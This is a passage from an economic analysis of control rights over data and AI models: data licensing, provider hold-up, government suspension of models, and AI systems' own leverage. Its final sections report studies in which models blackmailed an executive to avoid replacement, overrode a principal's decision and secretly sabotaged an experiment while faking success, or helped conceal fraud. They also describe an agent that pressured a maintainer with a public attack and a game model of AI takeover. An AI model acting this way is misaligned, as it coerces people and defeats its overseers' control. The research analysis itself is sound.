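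| Farm only | 8 | 3 | 61.5 |
| Both, with a copy each | 8 | 4.8 | 65.3 |
| Neither without the other | 5 | 3 | 51 |

When both parties can use a copy of the data, each has the incentive that owning a battery could give only one of them, and the net value comes close to the maximum of 68. Giving each party a veto is again the worst arrangement. If the farm starts with sole control, letting the supplier keep a copy for its own use loses the farm about 3.2 and gains the supplier about 7.0. Both are therefore better off if the supplier pays the farm an amount between these two figures for a licence at the start.

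The advantage disappears if the supplier's copy can hurt the farm. Suppose the supplier could sell yield forecasts to the company that buys the farm's milk, which would use them to push down the price. If this cost the farm 3 for each unit of effort it put into its notes, the farm would invest only 5, and the net value would fall back to 54.8. A licence should therefore let the supplier train its illness model but not sell information about the farm.

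### What the EU Data Act changes

Before the EU Data Act began to apply in September 2025, a farm like this one would usually have been in the table's first row, because the supplier had the records. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the owner or renter of a connected machine can obtain the data it generates free of charge, at the same quality as the supplier has, and continuously where feasible. The farm can also have the supplier send the data to another company, except the very large platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers.

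The supplier may use non-personal data only under a contract with the farm. It may not use them to learn things about the farm's finances or methods that could weaken the farm's market position, and it may pass them to others only to fulfil that contract. If the contract does not cover a new use, the supplier has to ask the farm. The Act therefore gives the machine's user most of the residual control right over this kind of data, which moves the farm to the second row. A licence for the supplier's model can then move both parties to the third row.

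The user's right has limits. The farm may not use the data to develop a competing milking robot or share them for that purpose, although another company may use them to build a competing illness-detection service. The supplier can withhold trade secrets if it and the farm cannot agree on how to protect them. In exceptional cases, it can refuse access altogether if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. It must then give written reasons and notify the authorities, and the farm can complain. Data about the farm's workers are personal, so the GDPR also applies to those data.

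The farm can also sign the right away. Before a contract for a digital service, the supplier must state the purposes for which it will use the data, but "improving our products" might cover almost anything. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, business users may agree by contract to limit further sharing, or accept payment for waiving their right to use or share the data. A farm that signs standard terms without reading them could end up close to the situation in the first row again. The Act changes the starting point of the bargaining, and the gift-card experiment suggests that this matters, but the farm still has to negotiate its own terms.

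The law may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Greenberg Traurig, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, expects it to strengthen the rights of manufacturers and others who hold data from connected devices. For personal data, the member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it would let companies train AI on such data under legitimate interests, while people would keep their right to object. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, adds that the member states rejected a narrower definition of personal data. The final negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, and the current rules apply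 until those negotiations end.

### Bargaining together, and before training

A single farm has less bargaining power than the example implies if the supplier has many similar customers. Suppose a model trained on the records of n farms is worth 1,000n/(n + 10). With 100 farms it is worth about 909, and losing one farm reduces that by only 0.83. If each farm bargains alone and gets half of what its own records add, the 100 farms together receive about 42. If a cooperative bargains for all of them, can withhold all their records, and gets half of what those records add, it receives about 455.

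This is the best argument for an intermediary, and the Data Act allows one as long as users control whether and on what terms they share their data. The cooperative should take its fees from the farms and accept nothing from the supplier. Farms should also be able to leave it, so that it cannot exploit them or hold up the supplier for its managers' benefit.

The cooperative has to bargain before training begins, because afterwards it has little left to withhold except next year's records. Permission to train is also worth more than permission to store or display the data, because a farm can't take it back once the model has been trained. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the milk buyer will take over the supplier and use what the model has learned, which would cost the farm 100. The farm could accept 20 for its permission if it could withdraw the data in time. Otherwise its expected loss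 would be 30, so 20 would be too little.

Waiting for more information also has a downside, since data go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an estimate that text for training language models loses half its value in about seven years. A farm that is unsure could license one year's records for one model, and decide about the next year's after seeing what the supplier did with the first.

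## Choosing who can withdraw or overrule a supplied model

The company that makes the dairy farm's milking robots may rent the general AI model inside its illness detector from a larger provider. If so, it still has to write instructions for the model, test them on thousands of past cases and teach vets to read the results. Most of this work is a relationship-specific investment, and the provider can switch off the model it depends on.

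Moving to a different model is often expensive. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that developers build applications around one model's quirks, and that providers make switching harder by bundling models with their own tools. An instruction that makes one model flag a feverish cow might make another flag many healthy ones too, so the robot maker would have to repeat its tests even if the new model were better.

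### What a provider can change

A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, so the provider has real authority over the model, whatever the contract says about formal authority.

A provider can retire a service that others have built on. OpenAI let outside companies, such as the mathematical software maker Wolfram, offer their tools inside ChatGPT as plugins, and later ended plugins. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use this in *Going Headless?* as an example of a programme that a platform can close on its own.

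The supplier can also change the price. Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned in July 2026 after a suspension. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and needed usage credits after that.

Other changes affect what customers may do and on what conditions. A new safeguard can block requests that worked the day before. Anthropic's usage policy excludes certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to a description in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

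The most drastic power is the power to suspend a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers after receiving a government order that afternoon.

### How far hold-up can go

Suppose the robot maker pays $100,000 a year for its model and expects to need one for three more years. A rival offers an equally good model at the same price, but switching would cost $240,000. Ignoring interest, the provider can raise its price by up to $80,000 a year without making it cheaper for the robot maker to switch. A robot maker that expects this will adapt its product less closely to the model.

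Competition limits the increase but doesn't prevent it. If the rival's price falls to $50,000, the provider can still charge almost $130,000. If it leaves its price at $100,000, the robot maker will stay and pay twice what a new customer would pay the rival for the same service. When market prices are falling, a provider may therefore hold up a customer without raising its bill. A deployer should compare its bill with what a new customer would pay, rather than with last year's bill.

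Lowering the cost of moving helps more. If coding agents could rewrite and retest the application for $60,000, the provider could charge only about $20,000 a year above the rival's price. The robot maker can reduce the cost further by keeping its test cases and the vets' corrections outside the provider's tools, and by running the tests on a second model every few months.

Reputation also restrains providers, because one that exploits its existing customers will find it harder to attract new ones. This restraint works best for changes that everyone can see, such as a price increase. It works less well if the provider quietly uses less computing power on each answer, and hardly at all if the provider can blame a government for the change.

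### Owning the code but renting the model

Coding agents have made it cheaper for companies to write their own software, but Klotz (2026) argues in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that investors overstated the threat to most kinds of business software. An index of American software companies fell by about 25% in one quarter in early 2026, when many investors thought coding agents would free companies from their suppliers.

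By a common rule of thumb, running, maintaining and eventually replacing software accounts for 60–80% of its total cost, so even agents that wrote the first version for free would save only 20–40%. The saving could be larger, because the rule is decades old and agents now do maintenance too. But a company that relies on agents for maintenance also relies on them for longer.

Klotz describes the result as a hybrid in which a company owns its code but depends on outside AI to develop it. He expects building to make most sense for simple tools and for software that sets a company apart from its competitors. Companies will mostly keep buying regulated systems and those they cannot operate without.

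This dependence matters more for some jobs than for others. If a utility uses a model to write its billing software and the provider withdraws the model, the software keeps sending bills. The utility only has to find another model, or a programmer, before it next needs to change the software. If the model itself answers customers' billing questions, withdrawing it stops the service at once. A company that wants to own its software should therefore prefer agents that produce ordinary code, which it can run and inspect without them, over agents that do the job themselves each time.

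### Working through a larger firm's agent

Specialist AI firms, such as those that sell tax or legal software, depend on providers in another way, because their customers increasingly give tasks to a general agent, which then picks the tools it needs. Some founders and investors advise specialists to "go headless", meaning give up their own user interfaces and let the agent call their software directly.

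Hydari and Muzaffar think this suits some products and ruins others. The company behind the agent can copy a specialist's tool or make the agent try a competitor's first. It can also learn from which tools customers use and which answers they correct. Business contracts often forbid training on customers' data, but they rarely stop the company from noticing what sells. The company can do all this without having a contract with the specialist or breaching one. Open technical standards make it easier to connect a tool to many agents, but they don't oblige any agent to use it. The specialist is in a similar position to a shopping agent that a platform can refuse, except that here the agent's owner can refuse the tool.

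They advise letting go of work that a customer can easily check and take responsibility for, and keeping work that needs someone accountable. A tax firm could let any agent call its currency converter, but it should keep control of the accountant's signature, the record of how the accountant reached each figure, and the procedure for doubtful cases. These took years to build and are of little use outside tax, so only the tax firm has much reason to improve them. The same logic underlies Hart and Moore's rule that control should go to whoever makes the most important uncontractible investment.

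The customer also has an interest in this. If it moves its tax rules out of the specialist's software and into an agent's instructions, somebody has to keep those instructions correct whenever the law changes or the provider replaces the model. Hydari and Muzaffar call this burden "rule debt". Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often agents' owners displace specialists.

### Downloadable weights

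A deployer can escape most of these powers by using a model whose weights it can download and run itself. The developer can no longer raise the price of that copy, change it or switch it off. A licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer has to discover a breach and go to court to enforce it. Publishing weights therefore transfers practical control over continued use to anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it, though they may not always have the legal right to use it.

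The transfer also ends the developer's power to correct its mistakes. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish halting a harm, which they call recourse, from repairing, compensating for and preventing it. The provider of a hosted model can halt a newly discovered misuse for every user at once. After publishing the weights, it can only release a better version and hope people install it, and those who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

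In an intermediate arrangement, a provider installs a copy of its model on a customer's own secure systems. The US Defense Department has used Anthropic's Claude Gov models this way. According to the court order, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is installed. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving it.

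| | Hosted model | Copy on the customer's systems | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can keep the model running? | Provider | Customer | Anyone with a copy |
| Who decides on a new version? | Provider | Provider offers it, customer accepts | Each holder of a copy |
| Who can see misuse? | Provider, if it monitors | Customer | Often nobody |
| Who can stop misuse everywhere? | Provider | Customer, on its own systems | Nobody |

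The choice depends on how likely serious misuse is and how much of the harm a provider could prevent. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring its users 20 in extra value, because they could safely build on it. Someone might later find a way to misuse the model that would do 500 of harm to outsiders. A provider hosting the model would stop this after 50 of harm, so publishing adds 450 to the harm if the misuse occurs. Publishing is better if the chance of misuse is below 20/450, or about 4.4%. Putting a copy on the systems of a few vetted customers could give them most of the benefit at much less risk.

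These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real chance to within a few percentage points. But a developer cannot undo publication. If it hosts the model first, it can still publish later, after seeing how people try to misuse it. This is a good reason to wait before publishing a very capable model.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Governments can take the decision to withdraw a model away from its provider. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The two products share one underlying model, but Fable is for the general public and Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable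 way to check everyone's nationality.

The government acted on national security grounds. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that officials were concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models, and quotes experts who feared Mythos could greatly speed up cyberattacks if malicious users had access to it.

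Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The order did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, mostly by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no provider can yet make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard generally would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they use a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

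On 26 June, the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

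The government gained these commitments after Anthropic had trained and released the models and customers had built on them, which is when hold-up is most effective. The demands may still have been justified, because if the risk to third parties was real, Anthropic would have done too little about it without pressure. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of the bargain improved safety and how much reflected the cost of a long suspension.

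OpenAI instead delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Critics called the choice of companies unfair and opaque, and such delays can give the chosen companies an advantage. But delaying a release destroys less than withdrawing a model afterwards, because few people have built anything on the model yet. A government that wants the power to stop a model should therefore use that power before release where it can.

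The two cases also show a limit of keeping a second supplier ready. A deployer that replaced Fable with another American company's newest model could have found the same government had restricted that one too. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a deployer that had kept its application working on one of them would have lost quality but not the service. The order also suggests that coarse controls do more damage than precise ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks intrude on users' privacy but might let a provider obey a similar order without cutting off everyone else.

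### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the other big dispute of 2026, the government was the deployer. Anthropic's terms let the Defense Department use Claude Gov for much military work, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept those two.

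Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. On that day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws.

The department mainly argues that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, also warned that the company might disable or alter its model during one. By his account, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

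Anthropic replied that its tests had shown Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. It said it left military decisions to the military and had never objected to a particular operation. It also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, a court of appeals in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

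On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

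The dispute mixes up different kinds of control, including a remote off switch and contractual limits on use. Anthropic did not have an off switch, and Lin noted that the government had stopped relying on the claim that it did. The contract banned two uses and left every other lawful use to the department. A ban of this kind gives the provider a specific right, while the residual control right stays with the deployer. But Anthropic could not technically enforce the ban or see whether the department was obeying it.

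The remaining kind of control is training, which determines what a model will refuse to do. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic had in effect decided on these refusals months earlier, when it trained the model and set its safeguards for the general public. The appeals court's worry is reasonable if it means refusals like these, but they could happen with any company's model, so excluding one supplier does little to prevent them. Testing each model on realistic tasks before installing it would help more, though tests, like contracts, miss situations nobody anticipated.

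The call for an exception is harder to judge. Anthropic may have seen it as a concession, since the contract would otherwise have banned the use outright, but a commander with minutes to act would see it as a veto. The parties could have avoided this problem by agreeing on the exceptions in advance and letting the department decide on the spot whether one applied, with a log for later review. They would still have had to settle whether the two limits should exist.

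### When a private operator cuts the wrong costs

A government can also choose between running an AI-operated service itself and hiring a company to run it. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) analysed this choice for public services in *The Proper Scope of Government*, with prisons as their main example. A prison's manager can look for ways to save money and ways to improve the service, and no contract can specify either in full.

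A private contractor holds the residual control right over the prison, so it can make any saving that the contract does not forbid and keep the money. It will do so even if quality suffers, for instance by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards. To profit from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and it receives only part of what the improvement is worth. A public manager needs permission for both savings and improvements, and receives an even smaller share of their value, because the government can carry out much of the manager's idea without the manager. The contractor therefore cuts costs too much, while the public manager puts too little effort into either cutting costs or improving quality.

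An office might hire a contractor to run an AI system that decides claims for disability benefits. The contractor could save money by choosing a cheaper model, using less computing power on each claim or sending fewer claims to human caseworkers. The contract can set a deadline for decisions and a maximum error rate on a sample of ordinary claims, but it can't easily specify how carefully the system must treat someone whose illness fits none of the usual categories. People the system wrongly refuses may be too ill to appeal, so the harm may not appear in the statistics.

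Suppose each unit of cost-cutting saves 6 but does b of harm to claimants, and each unit of improvement is worth 4. As in the battery example, each kind of work costs half the square of the number of units. The contractor keeps all its savings and half the value of improvements, so it chooses 6 units of cost-cutting and 2 of improvement. A public manager who gets a quarter of the gain from each, net of harm to claimants, chooses (6 − b)/4 units of cost-cutting and 1 of improvement. The table shows the total value, including the harm to claimants.

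| Who runs the office | Mild harm (b = 2) | Severe harm (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 12 | 0 |
| Public manager | 7 | 4.4 |
| Best possible | 16 | 10 |

With these numbers, the contractor is better when b is below about 3.1. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude more generally that the case for a private operator is strong when improvements matter a lot and when contracts or competition can prevent harmful savings. Competition would do little to prevent them here, because claimants cannot take their claims to another benefits office.

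AI changes the comparison in both directions. A prison company has to replace its guards one at a time, but a contractor running an AI system can lower the quality of every benefits decision overnight by changing one setting. But the government can also test software more thoroughly than it can test guards. Before accepting each update, it could run the new version on several thousand difficult old claims that the contractor has never seen, and refuse the update if the results got worse. The contract could then specify some aspects of quality that it otherwise could not.

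Running the office in-house is only a partial remedy if the government rents the model, because the provider can still cut costs in harmful ways that its contract with the government doesn't address. A public office should test a rented model as strictly as it would test a contractor's system.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought governments should run their own armed forces but could safely buy weapons from private companies. A military AI model has features of both, because the government buys it like a weapon but it may do work that used to require an officer's judgement. They also assume a government that cares about quality, and warn that the case for public control weakens when officials use that control to reward supporters. Lin's finding that the government retaliated against a critic raises a similar concern.

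### Who should direct and who should stop

The deployer should normally have the right to direct a model, meaning to choose its tasks and settings from day to day. The deployer has made the investments that are hardest to recover, knows the service best and has to answer for the results. These are also the best reasons for letting it keep using a model it has built on.

Deployers care too little about harm to outsiders, and each sees only its own small share of a model's use. A provider can notice the same attack on fifty customers and fix the weakness for all of them. It also knows more about how the model fails, so it is the natural choice to hold the right to stop dangerous misuse. A government is a better choice when the provider profits from the danger or the harm would affect the whole country.

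Splitting the two rights has a drawback. A right to stop the model is a veto, and mutual vetoes gave the worst result in the battery example. The holder can threaten to use it for other purposes. This drawback is much smaller if the right applies only after a stated, checkable event, such as proof that users can get the model to help with a serious attack. Suppose that whenever the holder has the right to stop the model, it can demand half of what a deployer's work produces in return for not doing so. If the right applies at any time, the deployer keeps 50% of the return on its work. If the right applies only after an event that occurs in one year out of twenty, the deployer can expect to keep 97.5%.

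A list of events will have gaps too, so somebody needs the power to stop a model for a danger that nobody foresaw. That power should expire within days unless an independent reviewer who has seen the evidence extends it. It should cover only the dangerous function or users if the provider can separate them from the rest, and its holder should be able to ask only for a remedy for the danger. An agency that buys AI models should not hold the power to stop them for everyone, because it could use that power to win better terms for itself.

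Stopping a model can also do harm. If the benefits office's model suddenly goes offline, people who depend on the money will have to wait for it. Whoever holds the right to stop the model should therefore leave an older, safer version running if one exists. Otherwise, the deployer needs enough caseworkers to decide the most urgent claims by hand.

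## When the AI system itself has leverage or holds rights

In every dispute so far, a company or a government has held the power to withdraw a model. A model might also use such power for itself. Suppose the utility plans to replace the AI system that runs its battery, and the system learns this from the company's email. The system could get something in return for cooperating, such as another year in operation, only if its aim differed from the utility's and it could withhold or redirect something the utility values. It would have more leverage if the utility could not replace it cheaply.

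### When a system can hold someone up

An AI system's aim often differs from what people want because its stated reward is flawed. But the software that bought power at the price cap had a flawed aim and made no demands. To bargain, a system has to keep the same aim long enough to make a threat and offer to withdraw it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports mixed evidence on whether language models can do this. In some experiments the models chose as consistently as a textbook economic agent, but other work has challenged the idea that their preferences are stable.

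The leverage must also belong to the system itself. If the provider can retrain the model or restore an earlier version, the model's refusal to work gives bargaining power to the provider, which can charge for the repair. Likewise, an agent that negotiates for a company uses the company's leverage.

The cost of replacing an AI system limits what it can gain by refusing to work. Suppose the battery earns the utility $8,000 a day. With a tested second model ready, the utility might lose two days' earnings and spend $4,000 on the switch, so it should concede no more than $20,000 to avoid switching. If nobody can bid by hand and a substitute needs 60 days and $120,000 of fitting, the limit rises to $600,000. The limit rises because the utility has lost its other ways of running the battery, not because the system has improved.

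If the trouble lies in one copy's memory or instructions, the utility can easily replace it with a clean copy, but that doesn't help if the trouble comes from training, which all the copies share. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying one agent within and between firms makes mistakes coincide. Suppose a utility has ten batteries, and the system running each one has a 1% chance a year of refusing orders. If ten unrelated models run them, the chance that at least five refuse in the same year is about one in 40 million. If one model runs all ten and its copies always act alike, the chance is 1%. The average number of refusals is the same in both cases, but a utility can do without one battery much more easily than ten.

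A system that can do damage or reveal secrets may have leverage even if a replacement is ready. A second supplier does not protect the utility from what the system could do before it loses access.

### What models did in simulated workplaces

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of this kind of leverage on 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email at a fictional company. In the main test, the model's instructions gave it a goal that the company was abandoning. The model learned that a new system would replace it that day, and it also found an executive's personal secret. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the secret to threaten the executive in 96% of runs. A few models rarely did so, and one never did.

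Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals could produce such behaviour on its own, and no model misbehaved when both were absent. The replacement was ready in these tests, so the models' leverage came entirely from their access to email.

Anthropic built the scenarios so that causing harm looked like the only way for a model to protect its goal. For example, the people who might have overruled the executive were unreachable. Models generally chose ethical options when they had them, and Anthropic knew of no such harm in real use at the time. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often an office email agent would threaten anyone.

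The newest tests suggest that this behaviour has become less of a problem but that others remain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original threats. Anthropic attributes lower rates of misbehaviour to training on documents about its principles for Claude, on good answers to hard questions, and on a varied set of practice tasks. All three helped in tests unlike the training material. Most of these experiments used models whose initial training predated the 2025 results, so those models could not have read about the test.

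Lynch and colleagues searched 14 newer models for other failures and found models secretly altering code, helping a user hide fraud, mislabelling records to influence what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, a research agent had objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The project's leader had heard the objection and decided to go ahead.

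Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Across the 240 runs, models blocked or changed the experiment without permission 100 times. They told the team in 88 of those cases and hid it in 12, 11 of which involved Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, it made the experiment do nothing while appearing to succeed, and admitted this only when asked directly.

The agent took real authority over a decision its principal had already made. It asked for nothing, so none of this was bargaining in the economist's sense. The open interventions are less alarming, but they also matter, because an agent that announces it has stopped a job has still overruled the person in charge.

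An agent's aim can differ from its principal's without being worse. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a company's founder mislead investors. In one run it helped, then found stronger evidence and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. Outsiders might welcome the warning, but a deployer can't rely on an agent that may switch from helping the founder to warning investors.

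Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case that comes closer to hold-up. An autonomous agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a software library, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the change. It controlled nothing that matplotlib needed, so its only leverage was the ability to publish.

These tests show that a behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted scenarios to the models they were working with, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they had not found a scenario in which it misbehaves. The samples were also small. By their statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output expressed suspicion that the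 scenario was a test, and other models may have suspected this without expressing it. A model's written reasoning may also not show its real reasons, so it is hard to tell whether its behaviour reflects a lasting aim or a reaction to one scenario.

### Losing control without a bargain

People could also lose control to AI systems that never threaten anyone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. A company that mistreats its workers may lose them, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Handing over work can make sense for each person or institution that does it, and those who hold back fall behind their competitors.

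In the ownership model's terms, people keep their titles and votes while their fallback gets worse. They may not stop this, because each owner pays the full cost of maintaining a fallback but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose each of ten utilities can keep a crew that can run batteries by hand, at a cost of 10. Each crew is worth 6 to its own utility and 1 to each of the other nine, which could borrow it in an emergency. A crew is worth 15 in total, but its own utility gets only 6, so all ten let their crews go. Each ends up 5 worse off than if all had kept them.

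One reply is that people don't have to work to stay in charge. Shareholders and pensioners influence companies and governments without working for them, and AI systems that follow their owners' wishes could strengthen that influence. This reply is good as long as owners can tell whether the systems follow their wishes, but it is weaker for people who own little and get most of their influence from their work.

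Another reply is that human work may keep its value. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that even an AI system that is better than people at everything might still pay them to do some of it. Suppose an hour of a system's research is worth $1,000, and maintaining its own servers would take an hour away from that research. The system would gain by paying a person $100 to do the maintenance, even if the person took four hours.

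The argument depends on computing power staying scarce. If the system could run another copy for $5 an hour, it would never pay a person more than $5 for a job the copy could do in an hour. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade could end if AI came to compete with people for something they need to live, such as energy. And a job maintaining servers would give people an income but little say over what the servers do. The argument therefore makes mass poverty less certain but doesn't resolve most of the worry about control.

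### Selling the firm to an AI system

If an AI system's aims cause the trouble, one response is to give it better ones. When the agent is human and the owner cannot see the agent's costs, the standard way to do this in economics is to sell the agent the business. A manager who buys the battery for a fixed sum keeps every further dollar it earns, so she has every reason to run it well. This works if she can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk.

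Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reinterpret the sale of a firm to its agent for cases where the agent is an AI system. An owner's reward is whatever the asset finally earns, so granting "property rights" to an AI system could mean rewarding it for the final results of its work instead of for one narrow task. Selling it the whole firm would mean giving it the true human objective. Neither arrangement requires a transfer of legal title or a payment from the system.

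They use the example of a system that labels photographs on a social network. Its designers could reward it only for accurate labels, or also for the network's growth, advertising revenue, employee retention and avoiding bad publicity. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, it probably did some damage on all these measures. A broader reward would have reflected the offence even if no designer had anticipated that mistake.

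But people care about more than a company's results. A system rewarded with all of a battery's profits would still ignore the harm that aggressive trading does to other electricity users. Giving it the true human objective would solve this, but nobody knows how to write that objective down, which was the original problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present the idea as a direction for research, and its practical use is to make designers look beyond the nearest measurable target.

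Wider rewards can also go wrong when some results are easier to measure than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary. If pay depended on test scores, teachers would spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure.

The remedy needs adapting for AI. Suppose that trading a battery at intensity a earns 10a − a²/2 and causes wear costing 4a, which nobody can measure until years later. The best intensity is 6, which yields 18 after wear. A system rewarded for trading profit alone chooses an intensity of 10, which yields 10 after wear. A human trader whose bonus was halved might ease off, because trading takes effort, but halving the software's reward would change nothing, since an intensity of 10 would still earn the most. The designers have to add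 a charge for estimated wear or cap the intensity.

### The price of changing an objective

Designers will sometimes discover a better objective after a system has started working towards the old one. Providers can usually just retrain today's models. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a more powerful system that could resist, and compare changing its objective to renegotiating a contract. In a renegotiation, the old contract determines what each side must be offered to accept a new one. By analogy, the system's first objective determines what it must be offered to accept a second.

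Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 under its present objective, but only 70 by that same measure if its designers change the objective. A bonus of 30 would make it indifferent to the change. But a system that expects such a bonus has an incentive to increase it. If it could first arrange its work so that it expected 130 under the old objective, the bonus would have to be 60. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore advise considering later changes when choosing the initial reward. They call this part of their analysis speculative, and note that earlier researchers were not optimistic about designing powerful systems that would neither resist nor manipulate such changes.

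A more promising approach is to leave the system uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to accept correction. Suppose a system estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 60 and a 40% chance of causing a loss of 80. Going ahead is worth 36 − 32 = 4 on average. If a person who knows whether the plan is good can stop it, letting them decide is worth 36 on average, or 22.4 if they decide wrongly one time in five. But a system that is certain its plan is good expects 60 from going ahead and only 48 from deferring to the same fallible person. The system therefore has to remain uncertain through training and experience to keep its reason to defer.

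A system's willingness to ask for help could also indicate how well its aims match its designers'. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that human correction is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well-aligned one, because it changes more of what the system would have done. Counting requests wouldn't be enough to judge alignment, since a system could ask about trivial choices and not about those where it expected humans to overrule it.

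### The case for AI property and contract rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving legal rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and can pursue long-term plans. They expect many of these systems to have aims people do not share. Such a system would be its developer's property, and the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it. The system would have reason to prevent that. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks include people shutting down the AI system and the system trying to remove people from power permanently.

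| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI system with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. An AI system will obey while people exploit it only if the right leaves it with a payoff of more than 1,000, and people will prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999. People also lose something whenever they honour such a right, so an AI system has reason to doubt that they will.

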